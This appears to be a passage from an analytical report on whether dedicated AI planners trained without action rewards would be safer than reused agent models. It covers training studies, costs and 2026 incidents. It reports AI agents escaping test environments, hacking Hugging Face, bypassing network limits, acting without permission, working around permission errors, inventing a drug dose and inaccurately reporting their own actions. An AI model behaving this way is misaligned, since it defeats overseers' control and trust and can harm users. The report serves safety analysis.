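Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied a disposition that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. In simulated tasks with tools, all 19 open-weight models had a "bias for action": they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of checking what the user needed. In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. Qwen2.5-7B made up a dose of 1,500 milligrams and changed the patient's record.

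The study trained four small models on pairs of better and worse task attempts. In one kind of training, "better" meant safer, and in the other it meant more helpful, judged by how well the agent completed the task. After safety training, the same Qwen model asked the user for the dose.

Plaut then gave the models both kinds of training in sequence and measured how much of the first kind survived the second. For safety training followed by helpfulness training, the measure is

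(safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

On a scale from 0 (none of the safety gain survived) to 1 (all of it did), the average was 0.84. When safety training came after helpfulness training, the equivalent figure for helpfulness was 0.11 with one training setting and 0.04 with another, so the safety training removed almost all of the earlier gains in helpfulness.

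The result is encouraging because a developer who adds restraint to a finished agent trains in this second order. It also fits the experiment in which 10,000 chats nearly eliminated the misaligned answers. However, results varied between models, and Phi 4, the largest of the four, kept 40% of its helpfulness gain in one setting. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak, which would explain why it didn't weaken safety and didn't last through later safety training.

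The study measured behaviour on new tasks from a single benchmark. It didn't test whether a few more examples of helpful but careless behaviour would quickly restore the bias for action, so the safety training could have hidden the helpfulness gains rather than removed them. The safety training was also preference training on whole attempts at tasks with tools, so fine-tuning on written plans alone might have less effect on an agent's behaviour in a live session.

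### Copying the planner into a fresh network

A developer could distill the agent into a new model instead of reusing its weights. The developer would first fine-tune the agent to suppress its habits, then use it as the teacher for a student whose weights start from random values. The student can therefore learn a habit only from the teacher's outputs, which contain no examples of the habit if the teacher never shows it on the training prompts.

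The choice of distillation prompts therefore matters. Suppose the teacher is the GPT-4.1 model that gives misaligned answers 31.2% of the time under a coding prompt, and that 10% of the distillation prompts have that format. About 3% of the student's examples would then be openly misaligned, all of them in the coding format. Because the good and bad examples would again differ by context, the student could learn the same conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found such behaviour in models trained on as little as 5% insecure code.

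Leaving out every prompt that looks like a coding session would avoid this problem, but the student would learn little about planning in a codebase. A better compromise is to include them, have a judge discard the bad outputs, and test the student in live sessions afterwards.

Training a fresh network also lowers the risk of subliminal learning, unlike training a student built on the agent's own base model. But the fresh network has to learn language and general knowledge as well as planning, so it needs far more data than an ordinary fine-tune. The retailer doesn't have the resources for this, though a large developer that already distils its big models into smaller ones might be able to combine that work with training the planner.

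GLM-5's final distillation step offers no such clean start, because the student there is a later version of the agent itself.

### When the habit is part of the skill

All of these methods assume that a developer can suppress a habit and keep the skill, which may not be entirely possible. An agent that finds the nightly billing job has probably kept searching after its first attempts turned up nothing, and an agent that tries the administrator account after a permission error has also kept going after a failure. If action training taught the model one general tendency to persist, weakening that tendency would make the planner safer but also worse at investigating.

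Gupta and colleagues provide an indirect analogy. Their models learned to resist hints that named a wrong answer, but they did so by giving hints less weight, not by judging whether a hint was correct. They therefore also followed correct hints less often. In most cases, that drop was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as the drop in following wrong hints.

Their standard for a selective fix, which could also apply to planners, is that the useful behaviour falls by at most half as much as the harmful one. Suppose restraint training reduces the share of plans that work around a permission error from 30% to 10%, and the share that find the hidden billing job from 80% to 55% (the numbers are invented). The harmful behaviour has fallen by 20 points, so the share of plans that find the job could fall by at most 10. It has fallen by 25, so the fix isn't selective.

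Plaut found a similar trade-off between helpfulness and safety in agents. Across all the training configurations, changes in the two were negatively correlated (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once left the models on the same trade-off line, though this version had less training data.

But the trade-off between safety and helpfulness can be avoided. The training data included attempts by GPT-5.1, which scored well on both. An agent could do the same by using its tools to gather information first and acting only once it knew what was safe, but the small models didn't learn to do this. Part of the trade-off may also come from scoring agents on whether they finish the task. An agent that spotted the missing information and offered the user clear options typically scored 3 out of 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness. Offering clear options is most of a planner's job, so restraint might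 reduce a planner's helpfulness less than an agent's.

PEARL's results also show that suppression needn't damage unrelated skills. After PEARL had suppressed the insecure-code misbehaviour, GPT-OSS-20B answered 53.3% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the original model. But giving harmful advice to a bored user never helped the model answer such questions, whereas persistence probably does help an agent find a billing job, so suppressing persistence may make the agent worse at that task.

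If finding dependencies and working around permission errors partly depend on the same trait, restoring one could restore the other. A developer who notices that the restrained planner misses dependencies might train it on more debugging tasks and bring back some of these workarounds. It would be better to train it on examples where it should keep searching and others where it should stop and ask, though it might still not learn to tell these cases apart. When Gupta and colleagues made the training targets for one of their methods depend on whether the hint was correct, the fix mostly became weaker instead of more selective.

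### From planted behaviours to large-scale action training

The misaligned GPT-OSS-20B model learned its behaviour from 6,000 examples in about 560 training updates, while an agent such as GLM-5 goes through action training on a far larger scale. Dispositions from action training may be harder to remove than planted ones because the training reinforces them together with useful skills and across many kinds of task. Action training also mixes agent sessions with chats at several stages, and mixed data produced the most context-dependent behaviour in *Conditional misalignment*.

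But other differences suggest that dispositions from action training may depend less on particular cues than planted ones do. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, usually with its reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these conditions in experiments where an instruction explicitly asked for wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses, 11.6% of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned under that instruction, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's responses. Including the reasoning roughly halved the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3% to 3.1%. However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the agentic tests in the Anthropic study show that context can matter a great deal after real reinforcement learning.

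Agentic dispositions are also milder than the planted behaviours. A planner that requests slightly too much access may need only a small correction, but the excess is harder for a judge to detect and a test to measure. If excessive requests appear in 3% of plans before fine-tuning and 1% afterwards, the developer would need about 800 plans from each model to detect the change reliably.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize training a model first and fixing its behaviour later, which they call "fix it in post". They argue that researchers should study when and why a behaviour develops, so that developers can intervene during training. For planners, this would mean testing plans at several checkpoints during action training and keeping the last checkpoint before a habit appears. Those checkpoints would also provide the comparison model for the third test. A company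 that downloads only a finished agent's weights usually lacks such a checkpoint, so it can test for masking but has no good way to confirm removal.

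## Why do developers reuse the agent model, and what could change that?

Companies that train their own agents could build a planner from an earlier checkpoint, but most sell the finished agent in a plan-only mode. The agent already exists and is usually their strongest model, whereas a planner would need its own data, testing and updates. The cost probably wouldn't stop a large developer, but nobody has measured a safety benefit that would persuade customers to pay for a separate planner.

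### One model for many products

OpenAI has sold separate coding models, such as GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. But *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, presents one model for computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into both ChatGPT and Codex. The coding and general lines seem to have merged, although product plans don't show how OpenAI trained the models.

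A separate planner model would require more testing, because test results for one set of weights don't reliably hold for another. OpenAI describes retesting Astra against known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and attacking it with automated systems that look for weaknesses. OpenAI would have to run the same tests on a separate planner and repeat them whenever it updated either model.

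Adding a mode to an existing model is much cheaper than developing a separate planner model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes models that each offer three levels of reasoning effort, the highest of which adds an instruction to the system prompt. Plan mode also lets developers offer another product using the same weights.

### Specialists that developers merge

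Developers do train specialist models, but often only as a step towards a general one. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from an R1-series model to its general model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a more systematic pipeline, adapted from DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek first trained a specialist for each domain, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with that domain's prompts and rewards.

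V3.2 then went through a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, using the specialists to teach the general model. Men and colleagues also used on-policy distillation in their crafting experiments.

A developer with such a pipeline could add a planning specialist at modest extra cost, base its reward only on a judge's verdict on the written plan, and sell it before merging it into the general model. Merging would probably undo the benefit, because the general model would also learn from specialists trained on actions. The general model might then show restraint only when a request resembles the planning specialist's training data.

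*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that new models for software engineering have become rarer because Anthropic's and OpenAI's general models have captured the market. It describes an exception, Cursor's Composer 2.5. Cursor took the open weights of Kimi K2.5, trained them further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulation of its own coding software. Composer scored 63 on an index of coding-agent benchmarks, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting. Composer cost an average of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

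Cursor's Composer shows that a company can build a competitive specialist without pretraining its own model. But Cursor trained Composer on actions and mainly uses it to carry out plans.

### Gwern's case for agents

The independent writer Gwern makes the best-known argument that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives answers or advice for people to act on, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools.

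The economic part of the argument is mostly about speed. If a person causes half the delay in each decision a trading system makes, improving the AI can at most double the system's speed, so competition pushes firms to remove the person. Customers also want results more than advice. For example, a driver following a map would rather not have to drive.

This objection is weaker against a dedicated planner than against tool AI in general. A planner can pass its plan to an agent, so the customer still gets a finished migration. Reviewing the plan also takes little time compared with carrying it out. If the retailer's migration takes a week and an engineer spends an hour reading the plan, skipping the review would save 0.6% of the time. Skipping review would save much more if the engineer had to approve every action.

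The argument about intelligence bears more directly on planners. Gwern points out that an agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can match any tool and sometimes do better. An agent can also seek out the experience it most needs. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Records of expert work tend to lack the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A planner trained on good migrations may never have seen what happens when someone switches the website over before the copying has finished, but an agent could try it in a test environment.

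An agent that only communicates is close to an agent in plan-only mode. But Gwern's comparison depends on the agent being able to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and the masking experiments show that restraint learned in one context may fail in another. The comparison also concerns the best performance an agent could reach, whereas with a limited training budget, practice at acting can displace practice at planning, as may have happened in Zhu and colleagues' longer training runs. Good example plans can also make rewards for results unnecessary, as they did in Men and colleagues' crafting tasks.

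*Tools want to become agents*, an online post, adds that the best plan for reaching a goal will often use the planner itself, because a capable AI is one of its owner's most effective resources. This already happens in plan mode, where the model that wrote the plan usually carries it out.

### Drexler's answer

Drexler's 2019 report is the closest thing to a published reply. Gwern lists it as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler argues that customers value particular services, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. Developers can test components separately, reuse the reliable ones and have independent systems check each other's work.

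Drexler responds to the criticism that building many components could be expensive by saying that developers already work this way. They build separate vision, planning and speech systems and combine them in a self-driving car, so nobody has to start with a universal system and cut it into parts. That was a fair description of much AI development in 2019. Today a developer starts with a general model that can already plan, and a dedicated planner is an extra product, so this part of his reply is now much weaker.

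Drexler's reply about speed is more convincing. He expects AI to take direct control where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. For strategic decisions, he argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by choosing among them. Most plans for software projects resemble strategic decisions. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents have improved since then, but companies were still keeping people involved.

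Drexler also counts bounded, task-focused agents as services. He mainly argues against the idea that the economy needs self-modifying agents with general goals, so a coding agent with a plan mode doesn't refute him. Gwern's prediction has done better so far on the narrower question of which models write the plans.

### Cursor's SQLite experiment

In January 2026, Cursor found that a model specialized for coding wasn't its best planner. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment later that year, in which Cursor had swarms of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual, but no source code, tests, working copy or internet access. Planners split the goal into smaller and smaller tasks without writing any code, and workers carried out those tasks without planning.

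Cursor graded each database on a test suite with millions of queries, without telling the agents that the suite existed. It ran four combinations of models on both the old and new versions of its swarm software. After four hours, the new version's scores ranged from 73% to 85%, compared with 11% to 77% for the old version. All four runs on the new version eventually reached 100%.

The costs varied much more than the scores. These are the figures for the new version and for two runs that Cursor added to see what the strongest models would cost on their own.

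| Models | Cost | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $1,339 | Full |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | $1,928 | Full |
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $2,234 | Full |
| Opus 4.8 alone | $5,153 | Informal |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 | Full |
| Fable 5 alone | $20,057 | Informal |

The last two rows show why press coverage gives two figures for the most expensive run. The 15-fold cost difference reported by The Decoder depends on the $20,057 run, and Lin draws no conclusions about the quality of the informally graded runs. Among the four fully graded combinations, costs differ about eightfold.

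Most of the saving came from cheaper workers, which cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest run. In the cheapest run, Opus cost about $928 as the planner, or 69% of the bill, although it produced only a small fraction of the tokens.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5, and according to The Decoder, SpaceX recently bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model". The three cheapest combinations all include Composer 2.5 or Grok 4.5. Lin gives only one cost for each combination, so luck may explain some of the differences. The prompts mattered too, since Cursor dropped GPT-5.6 Sol from the comparison after it got stuck in runaway spirals that the other models didn't.

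Even so, the experiment shows that planning is already a separate, paid role. Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 filled it, and all four are general models that also work as agents. If someone offered a good dedicated planner, Cursor could try it without redesigning the system.

The experiment also shows some commercial pressure against restraint, because customers may see a restrained planner as faulty. Lin reports that agents had learned from working with people on existing projects to leave core code alone, even when it needed to change. Cursor therefore let agents make focused changes outside their assigned area if they left a comment explaining why, which was sensible for a database built from scratch.

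### What a dedicated planner would have to earn

The $928 allows a rough break-even calculation. Let *T* be the cost of building and testing a dedicated planner, *P* the present planner's bill for each run, *p* the new planner's bill, and *w* any increase in the workers' bill because the new plans are worse. The number of runs needed to recover the cost is

*T* / (*P* − *p* − *w*)

The assumed value of *T* is $5 million. For scale, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the computing cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.5 million. A planner built from an existing checkpoint should need much less computing, but the $5 million also has to cover example plans, staff and safety tests.

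| Dedicated planner's bill | Workers' bill | Saving per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unchanged | $928 | 5,400 |
| Half of Opus's | Unchanged | $464 | 10,800 |
| Half of Opus's | Up by half | $259 | 19,300 |
| Half of Opus's | Doubled | $53 | 94,300 |

In the second row, the developer breaks even once the planner has replaced about $10 million of planning at present prices. If a better model makes the planner obsolete after six months, it would have to plan about 59 projects of this size every day to break even. A large developer could probably manage this, but the retailer couldn't.

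Plan quality matters more than the planner's price. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus as a planner, but the workers carrying out its plans used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost $895 more. A free dedicated planner whose plans needed as much work as Fable 5's would save at most $33 per run.

The saving in the table, however, would come from using a smaller model or one that writes less. A small agent could provide it too, so the saving isn't a reason to leave out action training. A planner as large as Opus 4.8 would cost about the same to run with or without that training. To recover the $5 million, the developer would have to charge extra for safety. At a 10% premium, or about $93 per run, it would need about 54,000 runs.

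The $93 premium could be a bargain for a customer. If a failed migration costs the retailer $100,000, the premium pays for itself when the planner prevents one failure per 1,100 or so migrations. But such a small improvement is very hard to demonstrate. If 0.2% of migrations fail now, detecting the difference reliably would take about 28,000 migrations with each planner. A seller would have to rely on indirect measures, such as the number of unrequested steps or excess permissions in the planner's plans, and show that these predict real failures.

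A model without action training might enter the market more easily as a plan reviewer. Cursor tried reviewers that ran on different models with different training, and found that no single kind of review caught everything but that different kinds worked well together. Review also costs much less than the work under review. A reviewer can be useful if it catches some problems that the best agent misses, even if it doesn't plan better than that agent.

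### How incidents change the calculation

The incidents of 2026 have made agents more expensive to develop. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

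Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes another incident, in September, in which an agent that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

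A developer can train a planner on a judge's scores without giving it live tools or a network connection, so the planner would have far less opportunity to escape. The developer might also be able to keep training the planner while suspending work on agents, which would limit delays unless the pause covered every powerful model.

OpenAI has responded mainly by trying to improve the agent. Its safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to how reinforcement learning is graded. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software that other systems depend on. Both results could be right because the tests measured different things, but they give a buyer little certainty.

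### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to do so, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Rai reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and communicating with users. The September escape involved a different model.

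Mint reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI faced a choice between more persistence and less unauthorized behaviour. This is some evidence from a frontier agent that persistence and overreach are hard to separate. But it comes from press accounts of unpublished tests, which don't show whether the same training caused both.

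Continuing without permission would do little damage in a planner while plan-only mode blocks changes. Inaccurate reporting is more of a concern, because a planner could misdescribe the risks of a step or claim to have checked something it hadn't. The reports don't mention any tests of plans or any proposal to release the model only as a planner.

The decision also shows a disadvantage of using one model for everything, because a fault in how the agent acts kept the model out of both ChatGPT and Codex. A company with a separate planner could have updated the planner while it repaired the agent. The delay may not have harmed OpenAI much, though. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and expected to release more models soon.

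### Rules that depend on training

A law or contract could create a market for dedicated planners if its terms depended on how developers trained their models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods. It also imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither provision distinguishes training that rewards the results of actions from other training. The computing used to train a frontier model would presumably count toward the total for a planner branched from it, so making the planner a separate model wouldn't avoid the extra duties.

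Buyers could set a more specific condition. The retailer's contract might state that no reward used to train the planner depended on the results of carrying out its plans. A contract that only required a planner that takes no actions would allow EAGLET, even though its reward came from its executors' results. Ruling out any influence from outcomes would exclude Plan-and-Act's imitation of successful runs, and arguably even plans by engineers who had learned from past migrations.

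The retailer couldn't check the condition by reading plans, because fine-tuning can hide a habit without removing it. An auditor would need the reward code, the sources of the example plans and the history of every checkpoint the planner came from. A developer that trains its own models should have these records. A company that starts from someone else's open weights depends on what the original developer published, and few developers document their training as fully as Olmo's developers do.

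Public money could also change this, since governments can pay for a model that has no clear commercial case, as Canada and Germany have done with Scientist AI. A smaller grant could fund a controlled comparison of dedicated planners and reused agent models, which buyers and regulators lack. A developer has little reason to fund that comparison alone, because the result might show that customers should trust its main product less.
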